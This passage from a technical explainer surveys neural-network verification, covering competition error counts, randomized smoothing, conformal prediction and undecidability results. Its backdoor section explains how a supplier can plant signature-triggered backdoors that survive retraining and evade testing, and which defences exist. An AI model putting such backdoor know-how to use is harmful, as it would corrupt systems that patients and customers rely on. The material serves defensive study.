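A verifier can have bugs. The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer to a problem, so they compare the tools' results. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample. If the network's output violates the property, the reported proof is wrong. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed.

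In 2025, the organisers scored the regular benchmarks in two ways. The official scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with zero tolerance when they ran it. The alternative allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | Wrong answers, official scoring | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
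| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The counts include answers for which a tool failed to supply a counterexample. SobolBox is a special case because it tests sampled inputs and searches near the extreme outputs. Its positive verdicts are therefore test results, regardless of how the results file labels them, and its developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound".

The tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. If an output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.9999999, the property holds, but a check with a tolerance of one millionth would accept that maximum as a violation. Since 2026, a counterexample that depends on the tolerance has not counted against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases remain because the organisers' own run of the network also involves rounding.

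The CIFAR-100 results show why a customer should look beyond the ranking. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradict each other on at least 19 problems. NNV still came first on this benchmark in the official scoring. With the tolerance, the organisers counted 19 wrong answers for NNV across all the regular benchmarks, which matches that minimum. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, and its use here might explain the conflict.

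Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One consists of the 3-SAT networks, whose correct answers are known. In the other, SoundnessBench, every problem contains a counterexample that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, so any reported proof points to a bug. Passing these tests is reassuring but doesn't prove that a verifier is free of bugs.

### Certificates that others can check

A proof certificate would let an outsider check a result without trusting the verifier. It lists the cases into which the verifier divided the region and explains why each contains no violation. The explanation can be a short calculation. In the earlier network with y = h₁ − h₂, one case is x ≥ 0, where h₁ and h₂ both equal x. Subtracting gives y = 0, which rules out a y above 0.25. The checker has to repeat this subtraction, do the same for negative x, and confirm that the two cases cover the region.

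A program that only checks such steps can be much simpler than a verifier and easier to inspect. It also wouldn't matter whether a person or an AI tool had written the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues cite three papers on producing certificates and say that requiring certificates in the competition is a long-term goal. For now, tools must supply evidence only when they claim a property is false.

But a certificate for a hard problem can be very long, and it does not cover rounding in the deployed network unless the checker accounts for it.

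### When the proof covers too little

A correct proof can cover little of a system's actual use. The CIFAR-100 problems concern 100 photographs for each of two networks, and the camera movements in the indoor benchmark are far smaller than those of a moving robot. Likewise, a proof of the noise clause for all 200 named X-rays would not extend to the next patient's X-ray.

The maker can combine proof with sampling to estimate how often a verifier would succeed on future patients' X-rays. Suppose the maker draws 200 flagged X-rays at random and the verifier proves the noise property for 190 of them. The Wilson interval for the success rate then runs from 91.0 to 97.3 per cent. This estimate applies to flagged X-rays from the same source, with the same network and time limit.

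### A verified network inside a larger proof

When a network controls something, proving a property of a single output is rarely enough. *Vancomycert* presents a case study of a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high blood concentrations. The network receives the concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and proposes a dose every 12 hours. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons. The goal was to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

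A verifier that considers one run of the network cannot prove this, because the result also depends on how the body absorbs and removes the drug. The researchers therefore divided the proof. Marabou checks a property of the network:

for every permitted patient state: c + peak(d) ≤ C_safe

Here c is the current concentration, d is the dose the network proposes, peak(d) is the highest concentration this dose causes on its own, and C_safe is the limit. If the limit is 20 units and the current concentration is 12, the new dose may add at most 8 units. In their model of the body, the peak is proportional to the dose, so the property is linear and Marabou can check it.

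The second part uses Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit, C_safe, until the next dose is due, and call its level at that point c. If the time between doses is long enough, the effects of all earlier doses have already peaked, so their total can only fall from c. The new dose adds at most C_safe − c, so the concentration stays within the limit until the following dose, when the same argument applies.

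The researchers state several limits. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an assumption, without a certificate, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation between the two programs could invalidate the whole proof. Some systems have no linear property strong enough for such an argument. The researchers also use a simplified model of the body and simulated patients, and they did not evaluate how well the trained network treats patients.

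A network that gave almost no drug would satisfy the theorem but leave the patient's infection untreated. Also, as written, the total concentration includes only the doses the network has given, not any vancomycin already in the blood at the start.

Even so, dividing the work is useful because each tool handles the part it can manage. *Vancomycert* reports that Teuber and colleagues did something similar for aircraft collision avoidance. They started from a set of manoeuvres already proven safe for unlimited time and derived the property a network must satisfy to stay within that set. This addresses a gap in the earlier aircraft proofs, which covered only the network's scores.

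### Verifying a small part of a robot's controller

The networks that control robots following spoken or written instructions are far too large to verify. Corsi and colleagues therefore put a small network after the large one. The large network takes camera images and instructions and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 neurons, takes this list and readings from safety sensors, such as distances to obstacles, and outputs the action.

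The safety property must hold for every possible list of numbers, so it does not depend on whether the large network interpreted the instruction correctly. A program identifies the input regions where the small network's choice is safe. Outside them, a separate safeguard checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations in any of their simulated environments, but their guarantee is probabilistic because the program estimates the safe regions by sampling. The guarantee also assumes that the sensor readings are right and that the written property correctly describes what is dangerous.

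### What the maker of the X-ray network could attempt

The most promising property for the invented X-ray network is one in which few quantities vary. The maker could take one flagged X-ray and ask whether any combination of brightness and contrast removes the flag. Each pixel's brightness p becomes

a·p + b

where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between −20 and 20 grey levels. A verifier can treat this formula as an extra first layer, so that the network has two inputs, a and b, instead of a million. (A few more ReLUs can keep the results between 0 and 255.) In this respect the problem resembles the picture generators with five inputs. If only the brightness changes, and only by whole grey levels, the maker doesn't need a verifier at all, because there are just 41 images to run.

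The proof would apply to unrounded pixel values, but the image file stores whole grey levels. To cover the rounding, the maker would have to let every pixel vary by up to half a level, so the problem would again have more than a million varying inputs.

The noise clause already lets that many inputs vary, about 340 times as many as a CIFAR-100 photograph has, and the best tool of 2025 left more than a third of the CIFAR-100 problems undecided. The maker could still run bound propagation on all 200 X-rays, then run a complete verifier overnight on those with the fewest undecided ReLUs. Many of the 200 will probably stay undecided unless the maker trained the network to be verifiable. A narrower clause would have a better chance of being decided. For instance, if the clause covered only a damaged spot of 10 by 10 pixels on the scanner plate, just 100 inputs would vary.

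## Robustness guarantees from random sampling

For the X-rays that a verifier leaves undecided, the maker could try randomized smoothing, which replaces the network with a classifier that is easier to reason about. The new classifier adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an image can change before the most common answer could change. The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so it applies to networks of any size or design.

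### From a vote to a certified radius

Let f be the invented X-ray network and x an X-ray. A noisy copy of x has an independent random number added to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever answer f is most likely to give for such a copy. If f flags noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g flags every image x′ that satisfies

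‖x′ − x‖ < R, where R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The prediction is guaranteed to stay the same for any change smaller than R, the certified radius. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), if p is 0.9 and σ is 0.25, then R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32.

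The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of x form a cloud, and the copies of a changed image x + δ form the same cloud moved by δ. Since the clouds overlap, f must also flag many of the copies in the moved cloud. The worst possible f leaves the points farthest out in the direction of δ unflagged, because these are rare around x and common around x + δ. It flags everything up to a flat boundary at right angles to δ and nothing beyond. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, and more than half of the moved cloud is still flagged as long as its centre has not reached it. With p at 0.9 and σ at 0.25, moving the image by 0.1 lowers the flagged share to 81 per cent at worst. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without further knowledge of f, because f could be this worst case.

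Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates it:

1. It runs f on 100 noisy copies and notes the most common answer.
2. It runs f on 100,000 fresh copies and counts how often that answer returns.
3. It calculates a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, it reports the answer and the radius. Otherwise it declines.

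In the best case, all 100,000 copies get the same answer. By the reasoning behind the zero-failure rule, the bound p then satisfies p^100,000 = 0.001, so p is about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so the radius is about 0.95 if σ is 0.25. More runs add little to the radius. Raising it from 3.81σ to 5σ would take about 24 million runs, all with the same answer.

A radius of 0.95 equals 243 grey levels, which is almost enough to turn one black pixel white. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, it is only 0.63 of a grey level per value. The random noise is about a hundred times larger, with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels.

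### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the voting version, g, and not to the original network, f, which may still change its answer after a tiny change to the X-ray. The hospital would therefore have to install g, and the maker would have to measure g's sensitivity again. The certificate also covers only one image and one measure of distance, and it doesn't show that the answer is right.

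Each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, so for 200 X-rays, the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 18 per cent. The maker can bring that chance down to 0.1 per cent by allowing each X-ray a 200th of the original risk, which reduces the largest possible radius only from 0.95 to 0.92.

In daily use the hospital cannot calculate g exactly either. Its software has to take a vote over a limited number of copies and decline to answer when the vote is close. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier declined to classify 12 per cent of images with 100 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker could also force the hospital's software to decline by changing an image until the vote is nearly tied. The software could treat a close vote as a flag, but that would produce more false alarms.

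### What certification costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, although a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports a certification time of 6 seconds with 10,000 copies on newer hardware. It also reports 52 minutes for a more elaborate competing method.

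If each run takes a tenth of a second, certifying the 200 named X-rays would take one computer 23 days, which is tolerable before a release. Certifying a new patient's X-ray would take nearly three hours, which is too long for a network meant to speed up urgent cases. *RRISE* (2026) likewise describes the method as difficult to use when answers are needed quickly.

Some shortcuts weaken the guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the noisy runs with a formula that approximates their outcome, and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. But it calculates the bound on p from the approximation, so someone would still have to show that the approximation is close enough for the actual network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation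 but hold on average over many inputs instead of for each one.

### Why the noise clause is out of reach

The noise clause allows each of 1,048,576 pixels to change by 2 grey levels, which can move the image a Euclidean distance of 2 × √1,048,576, or 2,048 grey levels. Even if the network classified 100,000 noisy copies the same way, guaranteeing robustness over that distance would require noise with a standard deviation of 537 grey levels, more than twice the full range of 255 from black to white.

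The X-ray with the faint line poses a worse problem. Erasing the line moves the image by only 548 grey levels, which is within the radius of 2,048. If g had this certificate, it would have to flag the image both with and without the line, although the collapse is visible only with it. The noise clause does not require this, because erasing the line changes some pixels by 10 levels.

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) states the general rule that dividing R by √d, where d is the number of input values, gives a radius for the largest change to any one value. Other kinds of noise would not help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that bell-curve noise already comes close to the best possible dependence on d. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*,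 Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove that any noise that gives such a guarantee for every possible network must grow in proportion to √d on nearly all pixels, until it overwhelms the image. Their result does not rule out methods that use the weights of a particular network, as verifiers do.

Researchers disagree about whether image size is also a problem for the distance that smoothing handles best. Cohen and colleagues point out that d does not appear in their formula and that larger images tolerate more noise. If each pixel becomes a block of four, averaging the block halves the noise, so σ can double. But √d doubles too, so the permitted change per pixel stays the same. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) claim in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the upper limit on R itself falls in proportion to 1/√d. They split each image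 into two smaller ones and smooth these separately. This raises the limit, but with two equal halves it still falls in proportion to 1/√d.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It depends on how well the original network classifies noisy images. Lin and colleagues show that it drops sharply if the network was trained without noisy images.

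Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided retraining by putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser was a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The proof still holds because f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. But the denoiser's errors can reduce accuracy. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that denoised photographs drift further from the originals as the noise increases. On an X-ray, a denoiser might remove the faint line along with the noise.

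The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. Brackets show the same classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images, where the source lists it for that radius.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Lei and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 64.0% |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 51.2% |
| 1.5 | 29% (57%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 40.0% |
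| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 32.6% |

(For radius 2.0, Cohen and colleagues' own summary lists a σ of 0.5 and an unperturbed accuracy of 57 per cent. With 100,000 runs, that σ cannot certify more than 1.91, so the table uses the 44 per cent that Carlini and colleagues list.)

Certified accuracy has risen a good deal since 2019, but most of the rise came by 2022. Lei and colleagues tested only 500 images, so their 40.0 per cent could plausibly be from 36 to 44, and their lead at the two larger radii may be due to chance. Their best accuracy on unperturbed images was 77.4 per cent. Carlini and colleagues' classifier reached 88.6 per cent without any noise. The noise added for a radius of 2.0 lowered its accuracy to 60.0 per cent, and only half of those correct answers were certified to that radius.

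The maker has to choose between certifying more images at small radii and certifying more at large radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, ran the denoising method with two noise levels. With σ at 0.5, it certified 64.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5 but none at 2.0. With σ at 1.0, it certified 47.8 per cent at radius 0.5 and 24.0 per cent at 2.0. They therefore let a second smoothed network choose σ for each image, which keeps the guarantee valid as long as the choice stays the same throughout the certified region. After further training, this version certified 60.6 per cent at radius 0.5 and 17.0 per cent at 2.0.

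On CIFAR-10, changing every value by up to 8/255 moves an image by at most 1.74, so a guarantee at a radius of 1.75 covers all such changes. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8 per cent of images at that radius, whereas the best network in the public ranking withstood AutoAttack on 75 per cent with changes of up to 8/255. Some of the gap arises because the certificate must also cover images with values changed by more than 8/255, and some may arise because the attacks missed failures.

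Unlike smoothing, limiting a network's Lipschitz constant by design requires no sampling. The radius then follows from the score and holds with certainty. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes networks of this kind with up to billions of weights, and reports an 8 per cent improvement over earlier work at radius 1 on ImageNet, where such networks had long done poorly.

### How often a property fails in a region

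A hospital may be content to know that harmful changes are rare. Probabilistic verification assesses how likely the network is to satisfy a property when its input follows a given probability distribution. Testers can estimate this likelihood from random runs with a stated confidence, but they need a great many runs to show that the failure rate is very low.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, calculate a guaranteed range for that probability. Their program samples inputs to find roughly where outputs change from safe to unsafe, cuts the input region into pieces along that border, and identifies pieces that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It then subdivides the undecided pieces, starting with the most probable.

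In the earlier property, only contrast and brightness vary. If the safe pieces have a total probability of 96 per cent and the unsafe pieces 1 per cent, the chance of losing the flag is between 1 and 4 per cent. These bounds are valid only if the probabilities correctly describe how contrast and brightness vary in the hospital. If all the failures occur at low contrast and an ageing scanner produces mostly low-contrast images, the true failure rate could be far higher.

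*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses samples to train decision trees that mark out regions of inputs leading to a desired output. The guarantee for those regions is probabilistic, and the paper notes that approximate methods often scale better but lose provable coverage.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It needs labelled examples that played no part in training. *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets out the calculation. For each of n labelled examples, a number Aᵢ measures how badly the right answer fits the network's output. For a new input, A(y) measures the same for each candidate answer y, and

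p(y) = (1 + number of examples with Aᵢ ≥ A(y)) / (n + 1)

The set contains every y for which p(y) exceeds α, the permitted error rate.

Suppose the maker has 99 labelled X-rays, sets α at 5 per cent, and counts "collapsed" as 1 and "not collapsed" as 0. A is the distance between the network's score and the answer. The set contains each answer whose distance is at most the 95th smallest of the 99 distances for the labelled X-rays, say 0.7. If a new X-ray scores 0.9, the distance is 0.1 for "collapsed" and 0.9 for "not collapsed", so the set contains only "collapsed". If it scores 0.6, the distances are 0.4 and 0.6, so the set contains both answers and a radiologist has to decide.

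*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) writes out the short proof. If the new X-ray is no different in kind from the 99, its distance from the right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the X-rays would not change their joint probability. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that this is a weaker condition than independent draws from one source.

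The guarantee is only an average over patients, so even the earlier program that never flags anything would meet a 95 per cent target. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee the same coverage for each input without returning uselessly large sets. The maker can still get a guarantee for a group, such as patients with collapsed lungs, by calibrating on their X-rays alone and flagging every X-ray whose set contains "collapsed". Sensitivity is then at least 95 per cent on average over the calibration samples the maker might have drawn. With 400 collapses, however, nearly half of those samples would give a true sensitivity slightly below 95 per cent, so the maker still needs the separate test and its confidence interval.

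A new scanner breaks exchangeability, because its images differ from the 99. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee for data that are not exchangeable, under which coverage can fall short of the target by as much as the sum of three error terms. The 95 per cent no longer applies to the new scanner unless the maker can show that such terms are small, which would normally require labelled X-rays from that scanner.

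## Mathematical limits on complete testing

Better tools may close some of the gaps that sampling, searches and verifiers leave, but mathematicians have proved that no tool can close others. Each proof rests on assumptions, however, and several of the best-known proofs do not apply to the invented X-ray network.

### What a complete procedure can decide

For the X-ray network, a complete procedure exists in principle. The number of possible images is finite, so a program could check any written property by running the network on all of them, although it would never finish in practice.

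Bollig describes a procedure that does not try inputs one by one and that also works for exact real numbers. It first rewrites the network as a formula. A ReLU with input z and output y becomes

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)

The weighted sums are already linear equations, so the whole network becomes one statement built from sums, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". For each part of the statement, the procedure builds an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the digits of numbers and accepts exactly the numbers that make that part true. It then combines these automata into one for the whole statement and checks whether the combined automaton accepts anything. The procedure always ends, although the automata can become enormous. In principle, a tester could use it to decide whether a loan network's output depends on the applicant's gender,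 or whether a small network always gives the same answers as a large one.

The proof depends on ReLU, but many networks use the sigmoid function, e^z/(1 + e^z), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Bollig shows that if the layers may use the sigmoid and two related curves, the general question is equivalent to a problem that Alfred Tarski posed about the exponential function, and nobody knows whether any procedure can solve it. This hardly affects the X-ray network. If the sigmoid comes only at the end, the score exceeds 0.5 exactly when the sum fed into the sigmoid exceeds 0, so the tester can leave the sigmoid out.

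Fixed precision removes the open problem because it makes the number of inputs finite, but it does not make verification fast. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verification remains NP-complete when the network calculates with a fixed number of bits.

### When memory or running time has no limit

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps some numbers in memory between items. Suppose the maker adds one that reads all of a patient's X-rays in order, however many there are. The maker wants to know whether any sequence can make the network's output reach ½. Bollig proves that no procedure can answer this for every recurrent network.

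The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that no program can solve in general. Given a few types of domino, each with a string of 0s and 1s on its top and bottom halves, the task is to determine whether some row of them reads the same along the top as along the bottom. For example, if one domino has 1 above 10 and another has 01 above 1, placing the second after the first gives 101 along both the top and the bottom. For other sets of dominoes, the search for such a row might never end.

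A recurrent network can check a row of dominoes by storing the top and bottom strings as numbers. Appending a digit u changes the stored number p to (p + u)/2, so the string 101 takes p from 0 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625. With a suitable coding of the digits, two strings are equal exactly when their numbers are equal. Bollig constructs a network that outputs ½ exactly when the top and bottom numbers are equal, so anyone who could tell whether such a network ever outputs ½ could solve every domino puzzle.

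This undecidability result requires sequences of unlimited length and a memory with unlimited precision. A real network with 100 memory values of 32 bits each has at most 2^3,200 memory states, or about 10^963. A program could in principle explore them all, so the question is decidable for such a network, but this method would be far too slow to use.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) found the same pattern for transformer encoders in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*. These encoders read a whole text at once and belong to the same family as today's language models. No procedure can decide, for every encoder, whether any text leads to a given output. Fixed precision makes the question decidable, but for some classes of encoder there is provably no fast method that handles every case.

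| System | Numbers | Does a complete procedure exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with ReLU | Exact | Yes |
| Layers with the sigmoid and related curves | Exact | Unknown |
| Layers of any usual kind | Fixed precision | Yes |
| Recurrent network, sequences of any length | Exact | No |
| Transformer encoder, texts of any length | Exact | No |
| Recurrent network or transformer encoder, sequences of any length | Fixed precision | Yes |

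For computer programs in general, the limits are stricter. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads a program and must decide whether it will ever perform a forbidden action. One program searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. No method can certify every safe program, because such a method could also identify every program that never stops, which is impossible. Finding ideal test sets in general is impossible for the same reason. Violations are easier to detect, because an unsafe program will perform the forbidden action if it runs for long enough.

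A time limit makes the gatekeeper's question decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, for some programs, run for nearly as long as the limit. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, these long running times came from programs built to cause them rather than from typical ones.

Two other papers apply Henry Rice's theorem that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that nobody can verify the alignment of AI systems that can run arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw the same conclusion for arbitrary models, but add that engineers can build provably aligned systems from proven parts. They also want a guarantee that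 every system stops after finitely many steps, but that alone does not make every property decidable. The program Q in the earlier argument about ideal test sets always stopped, but no procedure could decide whether it ever output 1, because it accepted infinitely many inputs. The X-ray network always stops and accepts only images of one size, so neither paper's impossibility result applies to it.

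### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026) claims in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that there is a limit that would hold even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

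In Hasan's set-up, x encodes one input, the system's output and a policy, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. T is any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one after another. The theorem is that, for all sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose T could prove one for n = 1,000,000. We could then write a program that lists T's proofs until it finds such a statement and prints the x in it. The program consists of a fixed part, say 10,000 bits, and the number n, which takes 20 bits. This 10,020-bit program would print a string that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

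The theorem is correct, but Hasan's conclusion that some compliant outputs cannot be certified does not follow from it, because a certifier needs to prove only P(x). The statement is unprovable only because of its second half, K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove K(x) > n for large n, whatever the policy.

Suppose a policy requires the network to flag every image whose average brightness exceeds 100 grey levels. A checker can compute the average and see whether the network flagged the image. This works as well for a plain grey square as for random speckle, which has about the highest complexity an image can have. Every compliant output then has a proof, however complex the image. Hasan's own remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to each output, also requires such proofs to exist.

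Some true compliance statements are unprovable for a different reason. Pérez-Acle imagines a program that searches a rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot contain that certificate, because the program would find it and make it false. The program therefore searches forever and is safe, but it is never certified. It needs to be only slightly longer than the rulebook, so a longer rulebook does not solve the problem. But the argument requires a program that can search without limit, and a network that passes an image through a fixed number of layers cannot do that. An assessor therefore has no reason to accept either theorem as an excuse for a missing proof for the X-ray network.

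### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in a neural network. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the network's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

Their first construction works for any network and uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of bits that the holder of a secret key can calculate for a given message. Anyone can check a signature with a public formula, but cryptographers believe that nobody can forge one in a feasible time. In outline, the supplier adds this check to the network. If the lowest bits of certain pixels form a valid signature for the rest of the image, the network reverses its answer, and otherwise it works as before.

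The supplier could remove the flag from an X-ray by changing the lowest bit of a few hundred pixels. This changes each pixel's brightness by one grey level, within the noise clause's limit of 2. A tester who can only run the network will not find such an image, because finding one would mean forging a signature. The hospital can't count on removing the backdoor by training the network a little further, because Goldwasser and colleagues built a version that survives such training.

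A tester who can inspect the weights might notice the added check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from that tester, but the proof covers only two simple kinds of network that rely on random weights. The supplier uses the prescribed training program and data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a secret pattern. Distinguishing these numbers from properly generated ones would require solving a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible for other popular training methods.

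The accuracy test remains valid whether or not there is a backdoor, because images with a valid signature practically never occur by chance. The interval for the network's sensitivity is right for ordinary patients but does not cover images that someone has altered on purpose.

A backdoor can be undetectable even though a complete verifier can settle any property of a finite network, because the theorem covers only tests that run in a feasible time, and a complete verifier may need far longer. Suppose honest training always produced robust networks and a fast, sound program could certify them. Every input to a backdoored copy has an adversarial example, so the program would have to reject those copies. It would then distinguish them from the honest networks, which the theorem rules out. So no fast program can reliably certify honest networks of that kind. However, if a sound verifier does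 prove the noise clause for one X-ray, even the supplier cannot use a key to remove that flag with changes of 2 grey levels or less.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Customers have some defences that don't depend on detection. They could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training, and that the proof doesn't help a customer who also relies on the supplier to design the training. Adding random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, can also neutralise a backdoor if the customer knows how much the backdoor changes inputs. But a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a backdoor that survives it.

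Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose a different method, which they illustrate with an addition program P that gives wrong answers for a randomly scattered 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and uses P to compute x + u, y − u, and the sum of these two results, in which u cancels out. All three answers are right at least 55 per cent of the time, so the user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common result, without ever learning which inputs P gets wrong.

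A customer could work out the answer to a suspicious input from the network's answers to random, ordinary-looking inputs, which the supplier could not have prepared. To do this, the customer must know how the right answers to different inputs are related. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that the method works when the right answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real networks. For X-rays, nobody knows a rule that would give one patient's diagnosis from those of random other patients.

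### Whether adversarial examples are unavoidable

Other theorems concern honestly trained networks. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies inputs spread evenly over a sphere in a high-dimensional space. If the sphere has radius 1, the squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√d in size. When d is large, nearly all points therefore lie very close to the equator, whichever direction we call north.

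Suppose a network is wrong on 1 per cent of the sphere. These errors are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. If the sphere has as many dimensions as the X-ray has pixels, √d is 1,024, and the cap begins only 2.33/1,024, or 0.23 per cent, of the radius above the equator. At least half of all points are therefore within that distance of an error. Reducing the error rate to one in a billion increases the distance only to about 0.6 per cent of the radius. For inputs like these, a network can avoid nearby errors only by making no errors or almost none.

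Real images do not spread evenly over a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), proved a more general result for images as points in a cube, with one dimension per pixel and brightness running from 0 to 1. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) rewrites their bound for a class of images that fills only part of the cube. The probability that the network misreads a random image of the class, or that a small change makes it do so, is at least

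1 − e^(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ))

Here n is the number of pixels and γ is the average squared change per pixel. The class fills a box of volume e^(−λn), so λ is 0 if the box is the whole cube and larger if the box is smaller. For large n, the bound is close to 1 if πγ exceeds λ. If λ exceeds πγ by more than a tiny amount, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

For a change of 8 grey levels per pixel, πγ is about 0.003. The bound then applies only if each pixel uses, on average, at least 99.7 per cent of its range, independently of the other pixels. If each used 90 per cent, the change would have to be about 47 grey levels for the bound to apply. In real X-rays, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness and lungs are always darker than bone, so the class fills a far smaller part of the cube. The theorem is true, but it doesn't show that small adversarial changes are unavoidable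 for X-rays.

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) similarly objects that these proofs rely on most points of a class lying close to its boundary. If natural images lie near the centre instead, the proofs do not explain why attacks succeed. The 2026 paper repeats an earlier theorem that a classifier can avoid adversarial examples only if the classes are concentrated in a small part of the space. But a network can still have adversarial examples when its classes are concentrated, and attacks on undefended networks show that most do.

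### Accuracy against robustness

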